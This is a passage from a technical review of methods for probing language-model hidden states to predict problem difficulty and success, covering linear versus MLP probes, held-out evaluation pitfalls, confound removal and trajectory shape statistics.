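Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) features, which count the words in each prompt and give less weight to words that appear in many prompts. The regression used neither word order nor the model's hidden states, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty. Prompt length alone reached only 0.15, so most of the correlation comes from which words appear.

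Hidden states also contain information about the words in the prompt. A linear probe could therefore reach a correlation of around 0.7 by detecting vocabulary that tends to appear in hard problems, even if the model never estimated difficulty. The probe's lead over the baseline, which is 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty, needs another explanation. That lead could come from word order, the meaning of whole phrases, or something the model computed about the solution.

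For the model's own success rate, TF-IDF reached 0.25 to 0.47, and the linear probe scored 0.15 to 0.19 higher. The probe is less accurate on this label, but vocabulary accounts for less of its accuracy. Comparing the probe's gains across labels is rough because a correlation of 0.74 is harder to improve by a given amount than one of 0.42.

Lee, Yin and colleagues tested for shortcuts more directly, with partial correlations, which measure how well two rankings still agree after removing what other variables predict. They controlled for the problem's topic, the prompt's length and the entropy of the model's first token, which measures how uncertain the model is about that token. The correlation between the probe's predictions and human ratings fell from 0.85 to 0.10 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0.82 to 0.29 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning-trained model,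 it fell from 0.87 to 0.43. Some of the lost correlation may reflect real difficulty, because an advanced topic can make a problem harder. Still, the remaining correlation of 0.10 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaves little for a more general sense of difficulty to explain.

The same probes also did worse on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark with five difficulty levels, where the correlation was 0.47 for Qwen, 0.41 for Llama and 0.25 for the reasoning-trained model. The reasoning-trained model had the highest correlation on DeepMath, so the ranking of models by linear decodability can change with the problems.

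A linear probe on word counts can even outperform one on hidden states. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. They changed one spatial relation in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath", and checked whether a linear probe identified the new relation. A probe on the hidden state that summarizes the whole caption was 7 percentage points above chance, compared with 37 points for a probe on word counts. A probe on the hidden states of the changed words was 93 points above chance. A probe can therefore do poorly at one token position and well at another in the same layer, and most difficulty probes use a single position near the end of the prompt.

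### Longer reasoning and weaker probes

Users can set GPT-OSS-20B to low, medium or high reasoning effort. In the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, the linear probe's correlation with the model's own success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. On a separate set of math problems, AUROC for predicting majority-vote success fell from 0.78 to 0.70 and 0.64, even though the share of problems the model solved rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent. The performance of probes for human difficulty barely changed.

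The TF-IDF baseline also declined, although it doesn't use hidden states. Its correlation with the success rate fell from 0.42 to 0.25, and its AUROC for majority vote fell from 0.68 to 0.58. This suggests another cause for the linear probe's decline than the one Lugoloobi and colleagues propose, which is a change in the hidden states that makes information about success harder to extract linearly. The probe's lead over TF-IDF in correlation with the success rate was 0.16 at low effort, 0.19 at medium and 0.15 at high.

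The label itself probably became harder to predict. When a model solves nearly every problem, five attempts per problem produce many ties at 100 percent, and chance plays a larger part in deciding which problems rank lower. A longer chain of thought also gives the model more opportunities to make or correct a mistake after the prompt ends. A probe on the prompt cannot predict these events if they depend on randomly sampled tokens. These effects could explain much of the decline, although the data do not rule out that the hidden states also changed.

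This experiment shows that a model can solve more problems while linear probes become worse at predicting which ones. Because it varied the effort of a single reasoning-trained model, it does not show how reasoning training affects linear decodability. Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-20B writes more on problems that people find hard, even when it can solve them reliably, and that this pattern is stronger at higher effort. The length of a trajectory therefore carries information about how hard people find a problem, which may not reflect how likely the model is to fail.

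### Testing for information that a linear probe misses

To look for nonlinear information about difficulty, Lugoloobi and colleagues used an MLP with one hidden layer:

ŷ = w₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ computes 256 different weighted sums of the hidden state h, and b₁ shifts each of them. ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero, and the last step adds up what remains with a second set of weights. Without ReLU, the whole formula would reduce to a single weighted sum. With it, the prediction can bend. Two units are enough to compute the absolute value of a number:

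|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

That would be enough to separate the states −1 and +1 from −3 and +3, the earlier example on which a linear probe failed.

If the MLP predicts held-out labels better than a linear probe, some of the information may be nonlinear. The linear probe may also have been badly fitted, which a researcher has to rule out first, or the MLP may have computed the label from simpler features that are encoded linearly.

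If an MLP does not improve on the linear probe, the result is even harder to interpret, because an MLP has so many parameters. Hidden states in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models have 3,584 numbers. At that size, a linear probe has about 3,600 parameters and this MLP has about 918,000. With only 640 labeled problems, the MLP may miss a nonlinear relation that exists.

An MLP probe can miss information that a linear probe finds. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), a ReLU MLP can in principle reproduce any linear probe exactly. If it scores well below a linear probe on the same hidden states, the fitting procedure has failed to find a solution that the MLP can represent, so the low score doesn't show that the information is absent.

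### Control tasks

The classic test for excess capacity in a probe is the control task from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe that memorized the tags in some sentences could apply them to others.

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On one layer of a language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because this MLP can memorize random tags so well, its extra 0.1 points on the real task are weak evidence of nonlinear structure. With 10 hidden units, the MLP scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 80.6 percent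 on random ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input during training, did not reliably increase selectivity.

Comparing representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the model's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorize.

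Later work criticized control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned weights can solve the control task by returning the tag each word had in the training data, and the most common tag for any new word. Control tasks also remove the ambiguity of real language, in which the same word can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control tasks ranked a new kind of probe as the least selective of three, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels depends only on the probe, since the representation may make some random tasks easier to learn.

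The method does not transfer directly to difficulty. Words recur across sentences, so a probe that memorizes their random tags can succeed on new sentences. But each problem normally occurs only once, and memorizing random labels for some problems does not help with others, so testing on held-out problems already keeps memorization from raising the score. An MLP can still learn for itself how wording relates to difficulty, and the main check on that is a baseline such as TF-IDF.

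### MLP probes on difficulty

The MLP results of Lugoloobi and colleagues differ between labels. The table compares linear and MLP probes on GPT-OSS-20B, with the linear score first in each cell:

| Reasoning effort | Human difficulty (Spearman) | Own success rate (Spearman) | Majority-vote success (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.58 / 0.44 | 0.78 / 0.79 |
| Medium | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.70 / 0.67 |
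| High | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.40 / 0.11 | 0.64 / 0.76 |

At high effort, the MLP raised AUROC for majority-vote success from 0.64 to 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning preserves the information but makes it less linear. For the success rate at the same effort, the MLP scored only 0.11, against the linear probe's 0.40. They suggest that here the information may have become less accessible altogether.

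The score of 0.11 can't support that conclusion. The linear probe found a correlation of 0.40 in the hidden states, so at least that much information was available, and the MLP failed to learn it. The MLP also scored lower than the linear probe on human difficulty, where nobody doubts that the information is present. Too little training data is a likely reason, since both comparisons used only 640 problems for training.

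The majority-vote comparison used much more training data. It averaged results over MATH, GSM8K and AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition problems. The training sets had 6,000 problems for MATH, 4,784 for GSM8K and 598 from earlier AIME exams. The two MLP comparisons used different problems, labels and amounts of training data, so it is unclear which of these made the results differ.

The gain from 0.64 to 0.76 is also uncertain. At high effort, the model solved 28 of the 30 AIME-2025 problems (93.3 percent) by majority vote, so AUROC on that dataset depends on how a probe ranks just two failures. If one of them moved from one end of the ranking to the other, AUROC would change by 0.5. If the three datasets count equally, the average would change by 0.17, which is more than the whole gap between the MLP and the linear probe. At medium effort, the MLP did slightly worse than the linear probe,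 so there is no steady trend toward a nonlinear signal.

On programming problems, the same study found that the MLP did not outperform the linear probe in any of six comparisons. The probes predicted whether at least one of five attempts would succeed. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, AUROC was 0.91 with the linear probe and 0.56 with the MLP, which again clearly failed to fit. The training set had 458 problems, and the model solved only 14 percent of the benchmark. For the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.08 higher than the MLP's.

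### Linear and MLP probes on other properties

Two recent studies of factual errors show how much a comparison of linear and nonlinear probes can depend on the fitting method and the label. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave three language models questions paired with correct or false answers and fitted probes to tell them apart. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, an MLP with 256 hidden units came within 0.002 AUROC of a logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights.

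Whether the linear probe outperformed the nonlinear one depended on the strength of its penalty. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, an MLP had an average AUROC of 0.950, while a logistic regression had 0.935 with a weak penalty and 0.957 with one 1,000 times as strong. Testing only the weak penalty could have wrongly suggested that the signal is partly nonlinear. The choice of linear method also made a large difference. In the original models, a probe that used only the direction from the average hidden state of correct answers to that of false ones had an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for the well-tuned regression.

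These results apply to answers the researchers supplied. When Lee, Seo and Lim took the direction from one model's paired answers and applied it to answers the model had generated itself, AUROC fell to 0.477, no better than chance.

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for model-generated answers. An MLP beat the best linear probe in all three models, by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC. The training sets had between 643,000 and 1.22 million examples, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the gap. That explanation would be plausible for a smaller study, because in two of the models, increasing the training set from 20,000 examples to the full 1.22 million raised the linear probe's AUROC by 0.054 and 0.033.

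Another possible explanation is the label. Bhandari and colleagues added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. A probe therefore can't succeed by using features of the answer alone, such as its length. But suppose the hidden state has one coordinate c, equal to +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and another coordinate t, equal to +1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The added word is right when c and t have the same sign, so the label is the product c × t. The four combinations form the corners of a square. Opposite corners have the same label, and a linear regression predicting the label from c and t has an R² of 0.

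An MLP could compute the product from these two coordinates, even though each is linear. Its advantage would then come from how the label combines them, and would not be evidence that the model represents correctness nonlinearly. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The linear probes still reached an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71, so some information about whether the added word is right must also be linearly decodable from the hidden states.

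Researchers sometimes treat a poor MLP score as evidence for a linear representation. Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Activations as Features* that linear probes predicted essay scores better than MLPs in three language models, and concluded that the models represent essay quality largely linearly. The linear probes' scores do show that much of the information is linearly decodable, but the MLPs' lower scores add little evidence for this conclusion, because a well-fitted MLP should at least match a linear probe.

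Gjølbye and colleagues used linear probes to compare reasoning-trained models with their baselines. They used five-fold cross-validation on 500 problems per domain, so each probe was trained on 400. Lugoloobi and colleagues' MLP did worse than a linear probe even with 640 training problems, so adding an MLP to the comparison would probably not have settled whether the models differ in nonlinear information about difficulty.

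## How probe accuracy is checked on held-out problems

A probe with thousands of weights can fit the difficulty scores of 500 problems exactly, so its accuracy on the problems used to fit it is no evidence that the hidden states contain information about difficulty.

If two problems have hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) and labels 7 and −3, a probe with weights w = (7, −3) and bias b = 0 reproduces both labels. Other weights would match any other pair of labels. Each problem adds one equation, w · h + b = y, where h is the hidden state and y is the label. With 3,584 weights, 500 such equations have infinitely many exact solutions for any labels, even shuffled ones, unless some of the hidden states are redundant.

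Chance also inflates the scores of smaller probes. If the labels are random, an ordinary least-squares probe with p weights has an expected R² of p/(n − 1) on the n problems it was fitted to. For 500 problems, that is 0.01 with 5 weights, 0.50 with 250 and 1 with 499. Researchers therefore score probes on held-out problems, which are not used to fit the probe or choose its settings.

### The protocol of the programming study

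Gjølbye and colleagues fitted separate probes for each model and domain. They used the hidden state at the last prompt token, at every layer, to test what a model encodes before it generates anything. To test what it encodes during generation, they used the hidden states at ten evenly spaced positions in each solution, at five layers. They averaged the hidden states over the attempts at each problem, leaving 500 rows of data per domain. They also used linear regression to remove from both the hidden states and the difficulty scores whatever the length of the generated text could predict.

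Next, they standardized each entry of the hidden states to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across problems. Without this step, the ridge penalty would fall more heavily on entries that vary little, because these need larger weights to have the same effect on the prediction.

They chose the strength of the penalty, λ, from seven values between 0.01 and 10,000 by leave-one-out cross-validation. This means fitting the probe to all problems but one, predicting the one left out, and repeating this for every problem. The λ with the smallest prediction errors wins. Ridge regression has a shortcut that makes refitting unnecessary:

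error when left out = error when included / (1 − Hᵢᵢ)

Here Hᵢᵢ is the share of problem i's own label that goes into its prediction. If Hᵢᵢ is 0.9, the probe mostly copies the label, and an error of 0.1 with problem i in the fit becomes an error of 1 when it is left out.

Gjølbye and colleagues estimated accuracy with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the problems into five groups, or folds, of 100. A probe fitted to four folds predicts the difficulty of the problems in the fifth, and each fold is the test set once. Every problem gets a prediction from a probe fitted only to other problems. If the leave-one-out step uses only the 400 training problems, as is standard, the choice of λ doesn't use the test labels either.

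Even a held-out score can be above zero by chance. Gjølbye and colleagues used a permutation test to find out how often this happens. For each combination of layer and position, they shuffled the difficulty scores among the problems 100 times and scored a probe on each shuffled set. The test takes little compute with ridge regression because the slowest part of the calculation involves only the hidden states, which shuffling doesn't change.

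If k of N label shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the usual p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 1/101, or about 0.01. If 50 combinations with no signal are tested, on average about 0.5 of them will reach that level by chance.

As a last check, Gjølbye and colleagues fitted a baseline that does not use the model. It was the same kind of probe, applied to five features of the prompt: the number of characters, words, numbers and sentences, and the share of tokens that are distinct. This baseline had an R² of about 0.04 on programming problems and 0.08 on mathematics problems. The best probes on hidden states during generation reached 0.22 to 0.37 on programming problems in the six reasoning-trained models.

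### Keeping attempts at one problem together

Averaging over attempts prevents the serious error of testing the probe on problems it was trained on. If a researcher kept all five attempts at each of the 500 problems as separate rows and assigned the 2,500 rows to folds at random, the training data would include another attempt at the same problem, with the same difficulty score, for more than 99 percent of the test rows.

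All five attempts at a problem have the same hidden state at the last prompt token, so splitting the data by attempt would test the probe on exact copies of its training data. With a weak penalty, its R² could approach 1 even if the difficulty scores were random. Choosing the penalty by leave-one-out validation would make this worse, because copies of each left-out attempt would remain in the training data, favoring a weak penalty that lets the probe memorize them.

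A permutation test can also fail to reveal the error. If the researcher shuffles the 2,500 labels row by row, copies of the same hidden state get different labels, so the probe no longer benefits from memorizing them. The shuffled scores fall to around zero, which makes the inflated real score look highly significant. Shuffling by problem would reveal the error, because copies would still share a label and the shuffled scores would be as high as the real one.

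Researchers who need a separate row for each hidden state can assign whole problems to folds. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a study of 25 reasoning tasks. They copied single hidden states from a model's chain of thought into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was right. They then trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the copied state. Because one chain supplies many similar states, they kept all the states for a question in the same fold. The average AUROC on held-out questions was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

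### Choosing the layer before seeing the scores

Picking the best layer and position also inflates the score, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high by chance. Suppose the true R² is the same at all 50 combinations and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest estimate will then be about 0.07 too high on average, which is more than the surface baseline on programming problems. In practice, neighboring layers and positions give similar scores, so the real inflation is probably smaller.

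Gjølbye and colleagues report the highest cross-validated R² over all layers for the prompt, and over all 50 combinations for the generation. They don't describe using a separate set of problems to choose the best layer or combination, so these scores are probably somewhat too high. The comparison between models should be less affected, because the two models in each matched pair have the same number of layers and their best scores are therefore picked from about the same number of candidates.

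Shuffles run separately at each combination don't correct for choosing the highest-scoring one. To correct for this choice with a permutation test, the researcher can record the highest score over the whole grid for each shuffle and compare the real maximum with those maxima.

Nested cross-validation prevents the choice of probe from inflating its measured accuracy. With 500 problems, the researcher sets aside 100 and uses only the other 400 to choose the layer, position and penalty, for example by fitting probes on 320 and comparing them on 80. The researcher then refits the chosen probe on all 400, scores it on the 100, and repeats the procedure for the other four folds. The chosen layer may differ between folds, so the result measures the accuracy of the whole procedure, including the selection.

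Studies from late 2026 differed in how they chose which layer to report. Mehrafarin and Konstas used one fixed layer per model for all tasks, so they didn't need to select a layer for each task by its score. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) probed for the misconception behind a wrong answer to a school mathematics question. They fixed the penalty and grouped the folds by topic, so the test questions came from topics absent from the training data. Their linear probes chose the right one of 23 misconceptions 41 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 9.6 percent for always guessing the most common one. But they reported the best layer's score on the same folds they used to choose it, so the percentages are probably a little high.

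Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, used the strictest design. Before seeing any outcomes, Bulut assigned 54 mathematics problems to training, 18 to validation and 17 to a test set. Bulut fixed the features, the type of classifier and the criterion for success in advance, then used the test set once. Because the test set has only 17 problems, the accuracy estimates have wide margins of error.

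### Removing length without biasing the score

Models write more on harder problems, so a probe could predict difficulty by detecting how long the text will be. Researchers commonly remove this confound by regressing each number in the hidden state on length and keeping only the residuals. If they fit the regression on all the data before dividing it into folds, the probe's score can be biased.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, studied confounds by decoding gender from brain scans. They tried to remove the effect of brain size from the scans, since men have larger brains on average. When they removed it from all the data at once, accuracy was too low, and in some of their analyses it fell significantly below chance.

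A score below chance seems paradoxical, but a small example shows how it arises. Removing a confound from the full data set makes every feature exactly uncorrelated with it. If the label closely follows the confound, the features also end up with less correlation with the label than random features would have. Any positive correlation in the training data then has to be balanced by a negative one in the test data. Suppose four problems have these values for a corrected feature x and a label y:

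| Problem | Fold | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Training | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Test | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | Test | −1 | 1 |

Over all four problems, the correlation between x and y is zero. A least-squares probe fitted to the first two problems learns y = x and gets both test problems wrong, with a test R² of −3.

The bias disappeared when Snoek and colleagues fitted the confound regression on the training data in each fold and applied the same coefficients to the test data. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* describes how to treat the label in the same way. Snoek and colleagues also found that discarding data instead, until the confound and the label were unrelated, made accuracy too high because it tended to remove the cases that were hardest to classify.

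Gjølbye and colleagues write that they removed length "before probing", but do not say whether they fitted these regressions within each fold or once on all 500 problems. Even if they fitted them once on all 500, the mechanism in the example probably adds little bias. They removed length from the difficulty scores as well as the hidden states, so the corrected scores no longer follow length. Their analysis code is public, so others should be able to check.

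Once the difficulty scores are corrected for length, the probe's R² measures how well it predicts the variation in difficulty that length does not explain. If the correction used each model's own text lengths, the probes for the two models in a matched pair had different targets. Suppose length accounts for 60 percent of the variation in difficulty for one model and 10 percent for the other. An R² of 0.3 would then correspond to 12 percent of the original variation for the first model and 27 percent for the second.

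Fitting the confound correction within folds is not always enough for a nonlinear probe. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, showed that the correction can add information about the confound to the features. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, averaging 0.30 for easy problems and 0.31 for hard ones, and the confound is the label itself. Removing the confound subtracts each group's average, so easy problems now have the values −0.30 and 0.70, while hard ones have −0.31 and 0.69. A decision tree can make several cuts along this scale and separate the groups perfectly. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, does no better than chance because both groups now average zero, so its best weight for the feature is zero and it makes the same prediction for every problem.

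Hamdan and colleagues found this effect in real data. In a data set of bank customers, removing the label as a confound raised a decision tree's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.98. When they first shuffled the features, which destroyed any real information, the AUROC still rose from 0.48 to 0.99. The same procedure improved an MLP's performance on seven of ten data sets, while a linear classifier performed worse, as it should.

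Using the label as its own confound is the extreme case, but weaker confounds also caused leakage in some data sets. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a suspected example, with many features and confounds that correlated strongly with the target. Conditions would be similar for a nonlinear probe on length-corrected hidden states. The linear probes in the programming study should be safe from this leakage.

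### Problem difficulty and the fate of an attempt

A good score on properly held-out problems shows that a probe has learned a pattern that extends to other problems from the same collection. That pattern may not be the one the researcher had in mind, and could be just the vocabulary of hard problems. The surface baseline of Gjølbye and colleagues would detect little of this vocabulary effect, because it uses counts and lengths but not the words themselves.

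Probes that predict whether an attempt will succeed have a similar weakness, because they may detect only that the problem is easy rather than that the attempt is going well. Bulut shows how to distinguish the two.

AUROC is the share of pairs, each consisting of one successful and one failed attempt, in which the successful attempt has the higher score. Ties count as half. Some pairs consist of two attempts at the same problem, and the rest combine attempts at different problems. If s is the share of pairs from the same problem, then

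pooled AUROC = s × within-problem AUROC + (1 − s) × between-problem AUROC

A predictor that uses only the identity of the problem gives every attempt at that problem the same score. All of its within-problem pairs are ties, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 9 of 10 attempts and problem B in 1 of 10, and a predictor gives every attempt at A a higher score than every attempt at B. There are 10 successes and 10 failures in total, which make 100 pairs:

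| Successful attempt | Failed attempt | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 81 | 81 |
| B | A | 1 | 0 |
| A | A | 9 | 4.5 |
| B | B | 9 | 4.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100 = 0.90, although the predictor uses no information about any particular attempt. In the formula, s is 0.18, the within-problem AUROC is 0.50, and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99.

As the number of problems grows, same-problem pairs become rarer. With 50 problems like A and 50 like B, only 0.36 percent of pairs come from the same problem. If the probe could also predict exactly which attempts at each problem succeed, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0018. With one attempt per problem, a common design, the pooled score contains no within-problem comparisons (s = 0).

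Bulut tested how well the success rate of other attempts at a problem predicts whether a given attempt succeeds. The predictor used neither the problem's text nor the solution. The data were 192,315 solutions that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had generated for 91,573 problems. Although 92 percent of the problems had only one other attempt, the AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut cites from studies of probes on hidden states.

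Bulut also reconstructed a published result in which a probe predicted success from the first few tokens of a solution. The data came from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Bulut then scored the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. The average AUROC was 0.496, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.466 to 0.527. It stayed near 0.5 at all ten positions tested, up to 512 tokens.

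The pooled score also fell, to about 0.59 after 16 tokens and 0.55 after 512. Bulut suggests that the early hidden states still carry information about the prompt, but that this information becomes harder to read from the latest tokens as the text grows.

A probe that learned mostly from differences between problems might miss a real difference between attempts at the same problem. Bulut checked for this by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before fitting a new probe. The new probe was at chance after four tokens and reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.556 after 32. Probes fitted to one problem at a time did well on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of those three, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning first. So the early hidden states contain some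 information about individual attempts, but the published score didn't depend on it.

When each problem has only one attempt, researchers can instead compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the question. In Bulut's single evaluation on the test set, this baseline predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83, and adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens raised the AUROC to 0.85. The confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so the evaluation showed no clear improvement but could have missed a moderate one.

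Difficulty probes are a different case because a problem's difficulty doesn't vary between attempts. Bulut's results matter to anyone who takes a difficulty probe's readings during generation as a sign of how the current attempt is going.

### Perfect accuracy from the wrong cue

Perfect held-out accuracy can also result from how researchers assembled the data. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether the language model Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning differently. It used 250 deductive problems, 250 inductive problems and 250 abductive problems (which ask for the best explanation of some observations), and took each type from a different benchmark.

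At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy in five-fold cross-validation. None of 5,000 shuffles of the labels matched that accuracy (p-value about 0.0002). But the questions for each type of reasoning came from a different benchmark, so the probe could succeed by recognizing the benchmark's wording or layout. For example, one benchmark had two answer options per question and the others had four.

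Cross-validation couldn't detect this, since every test fold contained the same three formats as the training folds. The permutation test couldn't either, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection to both the type of reasoning and the format. A low p-value therefore shows only that the hidden states are related to the labels in some way.

Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the source benchmark, the number of options and the response length from the hidden states. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, where chance is 33.3 percent. They conclude that the probe had detected only format, but this test can't establish that. The source benchmark and the type of reasoning matched one to one, so removing one also removed the other. A probe that had detected a genuine difference in reasoning would have failed too. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may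 have removed genuine signal.

Other evidence makes format the more plausible explanation. When Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written solutions with descriptions of the three types of reasoning, the closest description matched the intended type only 42.5 percent of the time. A better test would use problems in the same format that call for different kinds of reasoning. In the programming study, Gjølbye and colleagues avoided the most obvious version of this error by fitting separate probes for programming, mathematics and satisfiability, so a probe could not gain accuracy by recognizing the domain.

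### Testing on new datasets

A probe that has learned only the quirks of one benchmark should fail on another, so researchers can test a probe by fitting it on one dataset and scoring it on a different one without refitting. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this for all 600 ordered pairs of their 25 tasks. The probes scored above chance on 587 of the pairs, so most of the probes had learned something not specific to a single task.

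Accuracy dropped considerably on other tasks, however. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.84 on held-out questions from the same task, 0.71 on other tasks with the same type of reasoning, and 0.65 on tasks with a different type. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 0.80, 0.67 and 0.62. Some of the patterns the probes use on held-out questions are therefore specific to a task or to a type of reasoning.

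A probe may transfer successfully because it relies on a shortcut that the datasets share. For example, if hidden states from late in the chain of thought were more likely to produce the right answer in every task, a probe that detected only how far the chain had progressed would transfer well. Surface baselines and confound controls are therefore still necessary on the new dataset.

Failed transfer is harder to interpret than successful transfer. The difficulty probes of Lee, Yin and colleagues did much worse on MATH than on DeepMath. The probes may have relied on features specific to DeepMath, but the drop could also come from the labels, because the two datasets define difficulty differently and MATH has only five levels.

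The result can also depend on the score used. Suppose the true difficulties on a new dataset are 0, 1 and 2, and a probe predicts 3, 4 and 5. The Spearman correlation is 1, but R² is −12.5 because every prediction is too high by 3. A rank correlation measures whether the probe's direction still orders the problems correctly, while R² also depends on how close the predictions are to the true values. Gjølbye and colleagues fitted and scored their difficulty probes within one domain at a time, so their results do not show whether the direction that predicts difficulty in programming also does so in mathematics.

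## Measuring the shape of a generation and removing the effect of length

Shape statistics have no weights fitted to difficulty, so they can't overfit the way a probe can. Their main weakness is that most of them change as a trajectory gets longer, even if the model continues in the same way, and models write more on harder problems. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore removed the effect of length before relating shape to difficulty. This reversed the result for reasoning-trained models on programming problems. Harder problems had less direct trajectories overall, but more direct ones than their length would predict.

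### Recording the trajectory

Gjølbye and colleagues measured only the part of each generation in which the model works toward its answer. Reasoning-trained models mark this part with special tags. Instruction-tuned models don't, so the researchers used everything before the first sign of an answer, such as a code block for a programming problem or a boxed result for a math problem.

They recorded the hidden state at every tenth token, at five evenly spaced layers. In a 28-layer model, these are layers 0, 6, 13, 20 and 27. A 2,000-token solution gives about 200 states per layer. They analyzed each layer separately and mainly report the median of the five results.

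Recording fewer states changes the measured shape, because a straight line between two recorded states skips any detour between them. The path 0 → 2 → 1 → 3 has a directness of 0.6, but if a researcher records only its first and last states, directness is 1.

Bailey and Claridge (2026), in *Effect of sampling on the descriptive distributions of correlated random walks*, worked out how dropping points from a walk changes its turning angles. They studied two-dimensional walks with equal steps, in which each step tends to continue in the direction of the last. If one keeps every second point, each new turning angle is the sum of one original angle and half of each of its two neighbors. For small, independent turns, the variance of the angles is then 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5 times as large. The more points one drops, the more random the walk looks. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but their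 bending should also depend on the sampling interval. The statistics of Gjølbye and colleagues describe changes over tens of tokens, and the researchers acknowledge that these statistics may miss finer structure.

### Four shape statistics

Let h₀, h₁, …, h_T be the recorded states at one layer. Directness, or distance over path length, is

D = ‖h_T − h₀‖ / Σₜ ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖

Ecologists call the same ratio the straightness index and use it to study animal tracks. According to McLean's software guide, *Animal trajectory analysis with trajr*, the ecologist Simon Benhamou considers the index reliable for animals heading in a fixed direction but inapplicable to random paths. An alternative, sinuosity, uses the average cosine of the turning angles, which should not change systematically as a path of the same kind gets longer.

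The second statistic measures how unevenly a path bends. For three consecutive states A, B and C, the Menger curvature is

κ = 4 × area of triangle ABC / (|AB| × |BC| × |AC|)

The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through the three points. For (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), the triangle has area 1 and sides √2, √2 and 2, so κ = 1. If the three points lie on a line, κ = 0.

Curvature variability is the standard deviation of κ along the trajectory. A path can bend a great deal and still have low variability. The zigzag (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 1) turns sharply at both middle points, but κ is 1 each time, so its variability is zero. The path (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) turns only at the second middle point, but its curvatures are 0 and 1.41, so its variability is higher. Unlike directness, curvature depends on scale, and doubling every distance halves it.

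The other two statistics estimate how many dimensions a trajectory occupies. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the states vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. PCA90 is the smallest number of these directions that together account for at least 90 percent of the variance. If the variances along three directions are 6, 3 and 1, PCA90 is 2.

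TwoNN uses the distances from each state to its nearest neighbor, r₁, and its second-nearest neighbor, r₂, among the recorded states of the same trajectory:

dimension = 1 / average of log(r₂/r₁)

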